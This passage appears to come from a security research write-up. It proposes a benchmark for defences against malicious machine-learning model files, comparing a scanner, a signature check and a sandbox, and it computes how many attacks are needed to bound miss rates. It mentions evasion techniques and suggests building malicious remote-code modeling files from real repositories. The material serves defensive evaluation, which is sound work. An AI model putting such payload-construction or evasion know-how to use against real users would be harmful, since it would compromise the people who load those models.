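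The main result would be whether each attack achieved its effect, regardless of which control stopped the ones that failed. The researchers would also report the share of harmless models that worked, the added startup time, the minutes of human work per model and the number of exceptions people granted. They could run the benchmark with all eight combinations of the scan, the signature check and the sandbox turned on or off to learn what each control contributes. This comparison would show, for example, whether the signature check stops any attacks that the other two miss.

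The benchmark also has to be large. PickleBall had a perfect score on 84 models, but by the same 3/n rule that applied to RE-MOAT's false alarms, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 attacks with no misses, counting near-copies of one payload as a single attack. Even then, the limit would hold only for attacks like those in the set, so the adaptive team's results need a separate score.

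PickleBall's models, the published evasion techniques and Modelstamp's scenarios could all go into such a benchmark after relabelling. The largest gap is in remote code, because existing collections of malicious samples consist mainly of model files. Researchers would have to build malicious `modeling_` files, preferably by altering real repositories so that the harmless original can serve as the control.
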